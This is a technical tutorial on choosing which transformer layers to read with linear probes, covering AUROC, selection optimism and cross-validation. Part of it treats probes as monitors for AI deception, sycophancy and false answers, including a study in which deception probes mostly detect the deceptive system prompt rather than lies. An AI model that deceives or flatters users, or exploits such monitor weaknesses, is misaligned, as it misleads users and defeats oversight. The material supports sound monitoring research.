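# Choosing which transformer layers to probe: the best single layer or a band of adjacent layers

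## What a probe reads and what "oracle layer" means

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations while leaving the network unchanged. A probe on a language model might predict whether an answer is false, or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Probes need little extra compute because the model already produces the activations when it processes text. But a language model often has dozens of layers, each with its own activations, and the same kind of probe can do well at one layer and poorly at another. Whoever builds a probe therefore has to pick a layer, or combine several, without inflating the score they report.

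Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced fitting a separate linear classifier, or probe, to every layer. They studied image-recognition networks. In one of these, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, which favors reading the last layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, point out that such networks had learned a single task, and that the last layer need not be the best one in a model meant for many tasks.

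### Hidden states, layers and depth

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of numbers, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as reading from this vector and adding to it. An attention step reads the vectors of the token and of the tokens before it, and adds what it has gathered. A small feedforward network, the MLP, then reads the result for that token alone and adds again. For one token and layer $\ell$:

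$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $a^{(\ell)}$ is the output of attention and $m^{(\ell)}$ the output of the MLP. The vector $h^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, which is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. It has the same number of coordinates at every layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) probes for false answers in three models of roughly seven billion parameters, whose hidden states have between 3,584 and 4,096 coordinates. Probes usually read the block's output, but they can also read points inside the block. Odonnat and colleagues probed such points in nine language models, and the block's output was not the best place to read in any of them.

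To explain why depth matters, Alain and Bengio start from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory: if a network computes Y from X and Z from Y, then Z cannot hold more information about X than Y does. Later layers therefore add no new information about the input as a whole. They rearrange it, which matters because a linear classifier can use only what lies along a straight direction. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same picture as raw bytes. The bytes hold more information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the picture. For a single token in a transformer, depth also matters because attention can bring in information from earlier tokens that the token's own vector did not hold before.

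Sources number layers differently. According to *Model outputs*, a documentation page for a Hugging Face software library that many researchers use to run these models, the list of hidden states starts with the embedding and then has one entry per layer. A 32-layer model therefore returns 33 vectors per token, and entry 0 has not passed through any layer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) leaves out the embedding and counts layers from one, while Odonnat and colleagues count from zero.

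Researchers also use relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the stack, to compare models with different numbers of layers. Odonnat and colleagues convert a depth of $r$ per cent in a model with $L$ layers into layer $\mathrm{int}(\frac{r}{100}(L-1))$, where int drops the fraction. At 60% of a 32-layer model, this gives 0.6 × 31 = 18.6, which becomes layer 18. That layer is the nineteenth block when counting from one, and entry 19 in the Hugging Face list, so a reader who sees only "layer 18" can easily be off by one.

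### The readout

A text of 500 tokens has 500 hidden states at every layer, but the classifier takes one vector. The readout is the rule for reducing those hidden states to that vector. Lee and colleagues use the hidden state of the last token, which attention has connected to every earlier token. Odonnat and colleagues average the hidden states of the content tokens, excluding padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text.

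The rule for combining tokens matters when the evidence sits in a small part of a long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, compares several rules that score each token and then combine the scores. If one token in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.1 and the maximum is 10. A moving average that gives equal weight to the new score and the running average peaks at 5. With a linear probe, averaging the vectors and then scoring the result gives the same number as averaging the scores, so the mean counts as a readout in either sense. The maximum works only on scores. A layer's result applies only to the rule used, and a different layer may do best under another rule.

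### The linear probe and its penalty

The usual probe is logistic regression. Given a hidden state $h$, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output $p$ is the estimated probability that the text belongs to the positive class, say, false answers. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it the hidden state lies. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) fits a probe of this form at every layer, on the last token of the input.

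Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the following quantity over $n$ labelled examples, where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] \;+\; \frac{1}{2nC}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

This is the two-class case of the objective in *Linear Models*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn. The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared weights. Fitting with such a penalty is called regularisation. A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty, and the default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear model.LogisticRegression* is 1.0. Because the same penalty applies to every coordinate's weight, scikit-learn advises putting all coordinates on a common scale first. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* computes that scale from the training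 data and reuses it on the test data, which keeps the test set out of the fitting.

The penalty matters because the vectors are so long. When there are at least as many coordinates as training examples, a flat boundary can separate almost any assignment of labels, even a random one, and minimising the first term alone then leads to ever larger weights. Lee and colleagues train on about 3,300 of the 4,135 examples they get from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. That is fewer than the number of coordinates in the hidden states of any of their three models. A very strong penalty pushes $w$ towards the average hidden state of the positive class minus that of the negative class, so a useful penalty lies somewhere between that and none.

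### AUROC

Most of the studies of layer choice score a probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe for false answers gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two true answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in three of the four false-true pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

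AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the cut-off doesn't change it, but accuracy can change. The same probe gets two of the four answers right (50%) with a cut-off at 0.5 and three right (75%) with a cut-off at 0.3.

On this scale, Lee and colleagues report averages over three models and three datasets of 0.834 for the difference between class averages alone, 0.928 for logistic regression without a penalty, and 0.952 with $C = 0.001$, a penalty a thousand times the default. The 0.928 is doubtful, since another table in the same paper gives 0.950 for the unpenalised probe, which would leave almost no gain. Their comparison on instruction-tuned models is better evidence for the penalty. On the same layers, the score is 0.935 at $C = 1.0$ and 0.957 at $C = 0.001$. Two layers can easily differ by less than that 0.022 gain, so the results of a sweep with a badly set penalty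 may reflect the fitting as much as the layers.

### A layer sweep and its oracle

A layer sweep trains and scores one probe at every layer. The table gives invented results for a model with eight layers. The middle column shows scores from cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. The right-hand column shows scores on separate test data.

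| Layer | Cross-validated AUROC, training data | AUROC, test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The oracle layer is layer 6, because it has the highest score in the right-hand column. Someone who saw only the middle column would pick layer 5 and score 0.91 on the test data. The oracle gap, which is the oracle layer's score minus the chosen layer's score, would be 0.02. Always reading the halfway layer, layer 4, would give a gap of 0.04, and always reading the last layer would give a gap of 0.08.

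Odonnat and colleagues call such oracle figures a posteriori upper bounds, since computing them requires an exhaustive sweep and access to test performance. The bound covers only the options in the sweep, so a combination of several layers can score above the best single layer, making the gap negative. The oracle layer also depends on the test sample. With different test examples, layers 5 and 6 in the table could easily change places.

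### Which labels choose the layer

What we can claim from a result depends on which labels we used to choose the layer. These are separate from the labels used to fit the probe's weights. A supervised probe needs labelled examples to fit $w$ and $b$ no matter how we chose its layer.

The oracle layer is the layer chosen using the test labels. Its score is evidence that some layer makes the property linearly readable at roughly that level, but it doesn't predict how well a probe will do in use, when the test labels aren't available in advance. The score also tends to be too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on other data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average.

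Developers can choose a layer using only training labels by ranking the layers with cross-validation or on a validation split, a labelled portion of the data held back from fitting the probe's weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 32 layers by cross-validated AUROC on the training set and picks the earliest layer with the highest score before using its evaluation sets. A test score obtained this way is a fair estimate of performance on new data like the test data. It supports the claim that the procedure finds a good layer for anyone who has labelled training examples.

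Some rules choose a layer without using labels. They either fix a depth in advance, as Kramár and colleagues do when they read one layer from the middle of the model, or use the shape of unlabelled activations. If such a rule does well on a new task, one can claim that the choice of layer carries over to tasks nobody has labelled yet. However, a rule that needs no labels on a new task may still have been derived from labelled ones. Odonnat and colleagues recommend 60% depth for language models after finding the best layers between 50% and 70% on a benchmark of 24 classification tasks. Their rule does use labels on those 24 tasks, because the test scores suggested the 60% figure.

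The phrase "without oracle access" usually means that the choice used only training labels. Readers who take it to mean "without labels" will overestimate the result. Lee and colleagues use the phrase in their abstract to describe LayerMix, their method of averaging probes over the best-scoring layers, but the method starts by ranking every layer by cross-validation on labelled data. They also use "oracle" loosely. In one table, they apply it to the single layer that cross-validation selects, and that row has the same average scores on all three datasets as the row for the best layer. Either cross-validation picked layers as good as the best layer every time, or the two rows report the same measurement.

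### Supplied answers and generated answers

Studies of false answers also differ in who writes the text the probe reads. In the paired-example setting, the experimenter supplies it and the model only reads. The model reads a question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, and the probe has to separate the two resulting hidden states. Lee and colleagues use this setting for all their main results because it keeps the quirks of the model's own writing out of the measurement. The labels come with the dataset, and the probe can't use the topic to separate the answers, since both follow the same question. Other superficial cues can remain. Lee and colleagues tested answer length, which alone reaches an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 depending on the dataset, far below their probes.

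In practice, a detector of false answers mostly has to work on text that the model generates itself. Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot on this with one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 817 TruthfulQA examples. The oracle-layer probe reached 0.943 on supplied answers. They then used the difference between the class averages of the supplied answers to score hidden states from generated answers, and the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The corresponding direction in the generated text was almost at a right angle to the one from the supplied answers (a cosine of −0.095).

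The two scores are not directly comparable, because the 0.943 comes from a fully trained probe and the 0.477 from a simple difference of averages. That simpler method scores 0.815 on supplied TruthfulQA answers in the base version of the same model, and even compared with 0.815, the signal disappears on generated text. The pilot covers only one model and one dataset, but its result is reason enough to run a new sweep on generated text before using a layer chosen on supplied answers.

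## Sweeping the layers and picking one without inflating the score

Probing every layer takes little more compute than probing one, because most of the compute goes to running the language model, and a single run over a text produces the hidden states of every layer. Scores usually become inflated later, when the same examples are used to choose a layer and to report its score, or when held-out examples leak into the fitting.

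### The sweep, step by step

1. Set aside a test set and leave it alone until the last step.
2. Run each text through the model once and save one vector per layer, using the same readout as the final probe.
3. Split the training data into five folds. For each fold, compute the mean and spread of every coordinate on the other four, and use those numbers to standardise all five.
4. At each layer, fit a probe on four folds and compute its AUROC on the fifth. Do this five times, so that every fold serves once as the held-out one.
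5. Average the five scores at each layer and choose a layer by a rule fixed in advance.
6. Fit the scaling and the probe again at that layer, now on all the training data.
7. Score this probe once on the test set.

Suppose there are 5,000 texts and the model has 32 layers, with 4,096 coordinates per hidden state and two bytes per coordinate. The saved vectors take up

$$5{,}000 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

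or about 1.31 GB, which fits in a laptop's memory. This assumes one vector per text at each layer. Saving every token of 500-token texts would take 500 times as much, about 655 GB, so it pays to settle on a readout first. The fitting is also cheap: 32 layers and five folds make 160 small regressions, plus one for the refit.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong, because standardising the whole dataset once at the start is simpler. But doing so lets the held-out fold affect the scaling of the probe it is supposed to test. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoids this by fitting every stage of the pipeline on the training fold alone. The study uses the last token of the prompt to predict whether the code a model is about to write will pass its tests. Its pipeline standardises the vectors, compresses them with principal component analysis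 (keeping the directions that hold 95% of the variance) and fits a logistic regression.

Some studies rank the layers with a simpler probe than the one they finally use. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* ranks them with the difference between the class averages, which is quick to compute, and then trains five kinds of probe at the chosen layer. Three of the five are forms of logistic regression, which might have done better at another layer, so the paper acknowledges a mild bias. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) also ranks layers by the difference of averages, but with a single split. It fits on 70% of the questions in each labelled dataset, scores on the other 30%, and refits on all of them after choosing the layer. A single split is quicker than five folds, but the ranking is noisier because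 it depends on fewer examples.

### Why the highest score is too high

Each layer's measured score is its true score plus an error that depends on which examples were in the sample. Choosing the highest score favors layers whose error was positive. In the invented eight-layer sweep above, layer 5 had the best cross-validated AUROC, 0.93, but scored 0.91 on the test data. Selection optimism produces drops like this, although a single drop of 0.02 could also be chance.

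A simple model gives its expected size. Suppose $m$ layers all have the same true AUROC, $A$. Each estimate has standard error $SE$, and any two estimates have correlation $\rho$. We can then write the estimate for layer $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = A + SE\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right)$$

where $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ are independent standard normal variables. $Z_0$ is the luck that all layers share, such as a sample with unusually easy examples. It raises or lowers every score together, so it has no effect on which layer comes out on top, and on average it is zero. Only the layer-specific part contributes to the optimism:

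$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{A}_i\big] - A = SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)\big]$$

For $m = 5$ the last factor is about 1.16. With a standard error of 0.01 and uncorrelated estimates, the best of the five scores is too high by 0.01 × 1.16, or about 0.012. At $\rho = 0.9$ this is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$, which gives about 0.004. With 32 equally good layers the last factor rises to about 2.07, and the best score is too high by about 0.021 at $\rho = 0$ and 0.007 at $\rho = 0.9$.

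Real sweeps are probably closer to the smaller figures. Adjacent layers hold similar vectors and their probes are tested on the same examples, so their errors are mostly correlated. The formula also assumes that all layers are equally good, which makes it an upper limit, because a clearly worse layer rarely gets the highest score. The number of examples can matter more than either of these effects. At an AUROC of 0.9, a standard error of 0.01 requires roughly 500 positive and 500 negative examples. With 50 of each, the standard error is about 0.03, and the inflation in the best layer's score triples.

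The same thing happens with any choice among noisy scores. Kramár and colleagues read one fixed layer, but they trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This reduced the test error by 0.008 compared with the median starting point, on average across probe designs. The starting point that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they kept. Part of that difference is luck, as it is for an oracle layer, and part may arise because their validation data differ from their test data by design.

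### Nested cross-validation and held-out folds

The seven steps above give a final score with no selection optimism, because we don't use the test set to choose the layer. The chosen layer's cross-validated score is still too high, though, and researchers with too few examples for a test set may have no other score to report. Nested cross-validation solves this by running the whole procedure inside an outer set of folds. We set aside one outer fold, sweep the layers on the others using inner folds, choose a layer, refit the probe, and score it on the fold we set aside. We repeat this for each outer fold and average the scores.

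We never score a probe on examples that helped choose its layer. We may choose different layers in different rounds, so the average score measures the whole procedure of sweeping, choosing and refitting rather than any one layer. To get a probe for use, we run the sweep once more on all the labelled data. With 32 layers and five folds at both levels, the estimate takes 5 × (32 × 5 + 1) = 805 regressions, where the 1 is the refit in each round.

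Di Cicco used 444 programming tasks and one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. He drew 50 random outer splits into 80% training and 20% test data, and chose the layer and the penalty $C$ together by five-fold cross-validation inside each training part. The mean AUROC on the outer test parts was 0.881, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.008. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 50 test parts come from the same 444 tasks and overlap. In a separate sweep, the best layer had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.878, slightly below the nested figure, so picking the best layer did not visibly inflate the score. There could still be a little inflation, because the inner probes train on fewer examples and should score somewhat lower.

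Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much picking the best layer inflates the score. They used held-out-fold selection, which needs less computation. They probed 16 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for eleven properties of words and their letters, such as a word's last letter, with about 800 examples per task. They fitted a logistic regression at 12 evenly spaced layers and used three folds, keeping all the examples of a word in the same fold. For each test fold, they chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two folds. The highest point of the ordinary layer curve was 0.001 to 0.019 above the score from this method, depending on the task.

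These figures are plausible given the formula. An accuracy of 0.8 on 800 examples has a standard error of about 0.014, so 12 equally good, uncorrelated layers would give an optimism of about 0.023. Correlated and unequal layers should give less. Acharya and colleagues had decided in advance to restate their preliminary results if the optimism exceeded 0.03 and grew with the number of layers in the model, but neither happened.

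Held-out-fold selection reuses the probes from the ordinary sweep, so it requires no extra training, but it leaks a little information from the test fold. If the folds are A, B and C and A is the test fold, the layer is chosen by the scores on B and C. But the probe scored on B was trained on A and C, so the labels in A had some influence on the choice. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't run a fully nested version, so the true optimism could be slightly larger than they measured.

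The differences in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* are larger. They average 0.034 across 36 sweeps covering six models and three datasets, and the largest is 0.191. These are oracle gaps, so they include both the real loss from choosing a worse layer and the luck in the highest score. The loss and the luck are both likely to be large when data are scarce, and one of the study's main benchmarks has only 159 test windows, from four people.

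Choosing the layer on test data also biases the comparison between a middle layer and the last one in favor of the middle layer. The last layer is one of the candidates, so the highest test score can never be below the last layer's score. When the study chose the layer on validation data, the chosen layer scored below the last layer in 9 of the 36 sweeps.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares nested with ordinary cross-validation and concludes that selection doesn't inflate its scores. Ordinary cross-validation scored 0.005 higher than nested for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large. But both differences are smaller than the scores' uncertainties of 0.04 to 0.05, and the reported search covers only the number of dimensions to which the study compresses the hidden states, not the layer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about choosing layers.

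### Ties and near-ties

When several layers have almost equal cross-validated scores, researchers need a rule for choosing one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes the earliest layer with the highest score. For deception, layers 12 and 13 of its 32-layer model both scored 1.000, so it used layer 12. Layers 11 to 20 all scored at least 0.996, so any of them would have done almost as well on that data. The same rule gave layer 20 for high-stakes situations, with an AUROC of 0.949, and layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), with 0.940.

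This rule settles only exact ties. If one layer scored 0.9491 and an earlier one 0.9490, the rule would pick the later layer because of a meaningless difference. A more tolerant version picks the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the best. This may give up a little accuracy, but small changes in the data are less likely to change which layer is picked. Either rule is safe if the researcher commits to it before looking at the test scores. Without a rule, a researcher with ten nearly equal layers could easily pick the one that happens to do best on the test set.

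Near-ties between the best layers seem to be common. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) scores its probes with a partial correlation instead of AUROC, and finds that the top three layers differ by less than 0.015 in every model it tested. Picking the second- or third-best layer would therefore have changed the score very little. The range is 0.0006 in Mistral 7B and 0.009 in GPT-2 124M.

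A practical test for near-ties is to repeat the selection on different splits and count how often each layer is chosen. The procedure chose layer 30 on 16 of Di Cicco's 50 splits, layer 29 on 13, layer 33 on eight, and every other candidate on at least two. The cross-validated scores of all eight candidates lay between 0.873 and 0.878. These results support reading somewhere in layers 29 to 36, but they don't single out layer 30 or show that the signal peaks in that range. Di Cicco saved only those layers of a 36-layer model, and the two most frequent choices were the two earliest available. When the best layers lie at the edge of a sweep, the obvious next step is to extend it.

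### When the peak moves

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) measures how stable the best layer is in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. It uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing examples with replacement and finds the highest-scoring layer in each. The median of those layers is the bootstrapped peak, and the middle 95% give an interval. The table lists these peaks beside the layers used for the main results, which Kumar chose by a different rule.

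| Model | Layers | Layer used for the main results | Bootstrapped peak | 95% interval for the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 8 (30.8% depth) | 13 (50.0%) | 7 to 25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 33 (97.1%) | 6 (17.6%) | 1 to 32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 23 (47.9%) | 31 (64.6%) | 18 to 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 27 (43.5%) | 26 (41.9%) | 9 to 61 |

As the models get larger, the peak moves from 50% depth to 17.6%, then to 64.6% and 41.9%. The intervals cover most of each network, so this movement isn't good evidence that larger models represent deception differently. Kumar notes that the intervals don't contradict an earlier proposal that deception probes work best at about two-thirds depth, but they would be compatible with many other proposals too.

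An unstable peak can mean that the layers are so similar that tiny differences decide their order, so the exact choice hardly affects the score. It can also mean that the layers really differ but the sample is too small to rank them, so a wrong choice could lower the score substantially. The peak's position alone can't distinguish these cases, so it helps to also bootstrap the difference in score between the leading layers. Kumar's models look like the first case, since every layer beyond 30% depth has an AUROC above 0.996. In either case, the study has not located the signal at a particular depth, so it is more accurate to report a range of layers.

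Kumar chose the layers in the third column from a narrower range, excluding the first 30% of each model's layers. The honest and deceptive examples come from different system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), so a probe could score well just by recognising the instructions. Probes on all four models passed an AUROC of 0.98 within the first 15 to 20% of layers, which Kumar treats as a sign of this problem. In the 1B model, the chosen layer is the first one after the excluded layers, so the exclusion may have determined the choice.

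Excluding early layers is unlikely to solve the problem, because later layers can still hold information about the prompt. Kumar's results suggest that they do. Of the answers labelled deceptive, 29% to 41% may not have been, since they contained the correct answer despite the model's instructions to lie. In the 4B and 27B models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 whether or not the lie had succeeded. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that the model is working under a deceptive prompt, rather than that its answer is false. Fixing this would take different data, such as examples of deception that no system prompt asked for.

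### Related examples in different folds

Many probing datasets contain related examples, such as the same word in several prompts or the same question with a true and a false answer. If related examples are split between the training and held-out folds, the score will be wrong. When they share a label, the probe can memorise the word or question, and the score comes out too high. Acharya and colleagues had this problem during development, when their pool held only about 100 words. With random splits, a probe for a word's most frequent letter reached an accuracy of 1.000 in Qwen3-8B, with the peak at layer 2. When they kept each word in a single fold, accuracy fell to 0.358, against 0.309 for always guessing the most common answer. The 0.358 was too low, because each fold had only about 26 training words. With a pool of 6,000 words, the probe reached 0.845, although other settings had also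 changed.

Splitting a true-false pair across folds tends to lower the score instead, because the two examples have opposite labels. A probe that has memorised a question from its true answer will lean towards "true" when it is tested on the false one. Pair-aware folds prevent this by keeping both examples together, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses them to rank its layers. In nested cross-validation, the inner folds need to keep related examples together too. *The Confidence Manifold* groups them only in its outer folds, which protects the final score but could still distort the choice made in the inner folds.

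A near-perfect score in the first few layers is a warning sign, because those layers still hold much of the word's identity and the probe may be recognizing words from training. To check, we can give each word one random label and use it in all of that word's examples. Nothing about the word predicts the label, so a probe that does better than guessing on held-out data must have seen the same words in training. For pairs, we can swap the two labels in a random half of them. A score well below 0.5 then suggests that pairs have been split between the training and held-out data.

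### Surface features

An early peak can also come from the wording or length of the text. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probes for social bias in two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. In its more realistic setting, layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. The paper attributes this to the evidence being in particular words, which early layers represent most strongly. An early layer is the right choice for a probe meant to detect those words, but if the probe is meant to detect something more abstract, an early peak is a reason to check what else separates the classes.

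The usual check is to train a classifier on the surface feature alone. In Di Cicco's study, a classifier using only prompt length reached an AUROC of 0.657 in predicting whether the code would pass. Di Cicco then used linear regression, fitted only on the training data, to remove the part of each vector coordinate that length could predict. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so length explains a small part of the result. Repeating the sweep on the adjusted vectors would show whether length had changed which layer scored best.

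A length-only baseline won't catch every shortcut. One of Acharya and colleagues' tasks was to count how often a letter occurs in a word, and length alone gave an accuracy of 0.439, against 0.311 for always guessing the most common answer. After they balanced the lengths, classifiers given only simple features of the word still reached 0.61, partly because a word with no repeated letters can only give a count of one. Balancing the number of repeated letters and the choice of letter as well brought this baseline down to 0.404. Probes on only two of the 16 models beat their baseline in the original task, compared with 14 after the redesign.

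The EEG study also uses an untrained copy of each model, with random weights, as a control. In one of its sweeps, the untrained copy had the same early peak as the trained model. That peak must come from the input and the architecture, so it doesn't show that the model learned anything about the task.

### A different penalty at each layer

Using the same penalty at every layer can favor some layers over others, especially if the vectors haven't been standardised. Kumar deals with this by choosing $C$ separately at each layer, from four values, with three-fold cross-validation on the training data. Each layer then gets a penalty that suits it, but the sweep covers four times as many options, which adds to the optimism in the selected layer's score. Differences along the layer curve can also reflect differences in penalty as well as differences between layers.

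A best $C$ that jumps around between neighbouring layers or sits at the end of the range is a sign of trouble. In Di Cicco's study the most frequent choice was layer 30 with $C = 0.001$, the strongest penalty tried. An even stronger one might have done better, possibly at another layer. We can check by widening the range and by repeating the sweep with the same $C$ for every layer. If the peak stays at the same layer, the differences in penalty didn't create it. For the reported score, it is safest to choose the layer and $C$ together inside nested cross-validation, as Di Cicco does.

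### Random labels for the whole sweep

We can also test the entire procedure by shuffling the labels, running the full sweep, recording the highest cross-validated AUROC, and repeating this many times. The average amount by which the highest score exceeds 0.5 is the selection optimism for data without a signal. It will usually be larger than the optimism in a good probe's score, because an AUROC near 0.5 is noisier than one near 0.9. If the real sweep's best score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, luck in choosing among layers probably doesn't explain it. This control can't show whether a probe relies on surface features, because shuffling breaks their link with the label too. Acharya and colleagues used grouped folds and word-only baselines instead of a random-label control.

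A quicker alternative is to treat the sweep as many significance tests and require a lower p-value from each. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which probes for questions that leave out needed information, applies the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 49, the largest number of layers swept in its four-model evaluation, to get about 0.001. The study's weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, passes easily with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Passing shows that a signal exists, but the 0.686 could still be somewhat too high. Another of the study's results depends even less on the choice of layer, since every layer after the embedding scored between 0.885 and 0.934 across four models.

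## Why a signal spreads over adjacent layers, and how to test whether it does

Each transformer layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so a signal that one layer writes is still there after the next layer unless something removes it or buries it in noise. This often produces a layer band, a run of adjacent layers whose probes all score close to the best.

### What happens to a signal after a layer writes it

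Let $f$ stand for everything a layer adds, attention and MLP together:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + f(h^{(\ell)})$$

Each layer has its own $f$. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. If we take a probe with weights $w$ from layer $\ell$ and apply it one layer later, its score (leaving out the constant) is

$$w\cdot h^{(\ell+1)} = w\cdot h^{(\ell)} + w\cdot f(h^{(\ell)})$$

The first term on the right is the old score, and the second is what the new layer wrote along the probe's direction. The gap between the two classes' average scores grows if the layer writes more along $w$ for positive examples than for negative ones, and shrinks if it writes less. If the amount written along $w$ varies between texts for reasons unrelated to the class, the gap stays the same, but the scores within each class usually spread out more. A layer that writes nothing along $w$ changes neither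 the gap nor the spread. A layer can easily write almost entirely in other directions, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016.

To turn the gap and the noise into an AUROC, suppose that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, sd. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then has a mean equal to the gap and a standard deviation of sd × √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

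$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{sd}\times\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

In a hypothetical 32-layer model, layers 13 to 16 each widen the gap by 0.6, and no other layer changes it. The noise variance is 1 up to layer 16 and then rises by 0.05 per layer.

| Layer | Gap | Noise variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
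| 13 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.664 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.802 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.898 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.955 |
| 17 | 2.4 | 1.05 | 0.951 |
| 18 | 2.4 | 1.10 | 0.947 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 0.939 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 1.40 | 0.924 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 1.80 | 0.897 |

Only four layers write the signal, but layers 16 to 21 all score within 0.02 of the best. Layers 16 and 17 differ by 0.004, so a sweep with a standard error of 0.01 could easily reverse their order. The score rises from 0.664 to 0.955 in three layers, then falls by 0.058 over the next 16. With enough data, a probe retrained at each later layer would score at least this high, because it could keep $w$ or find something better.

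The width of the band depends on how the later layers change the gap and the noise. If the noise variance rose by 0.5 per layer, the probe's score would fall to 0.917 at layer 17 and 0.836 at layer 20. If layer 17 cancelled the whole gap, the score would drop to 0.5 there and the peak would end at layer 16.

A signal can also stay readable in layers after the model has mostly finished using it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B prefers. They then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. Steering had most of its effect between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at layer 23, but the probe generalised best at layer 32. A good layer for reading a property is therefore not necessarily a good one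 for changing it. The result is consistent with the signal remaining readable after use, but steering at later layers may also have less effect simply because fewer layers remain in which it can influence the output.

### How similar adjacent layers are

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a single linear map turns one layer's hidden states into the next layer's. They centred the two sets of vectors, scaled each set to a total squared length of 1, found the best matrix $A$, and subtracted the remaining squared error from 1:

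$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_{A}\lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y}\rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ holds the hidden states of one layer and $\tilde{Y}$ those of the next. The linearity score was about 0.99 in models such as GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. Subtracting the earlier layer's vectors, which leaves only what the block added, lowered the score considerably. The paper attributes the high score partly to the small size of each block's contribution, since most of the next vector is carried over from the previous one.

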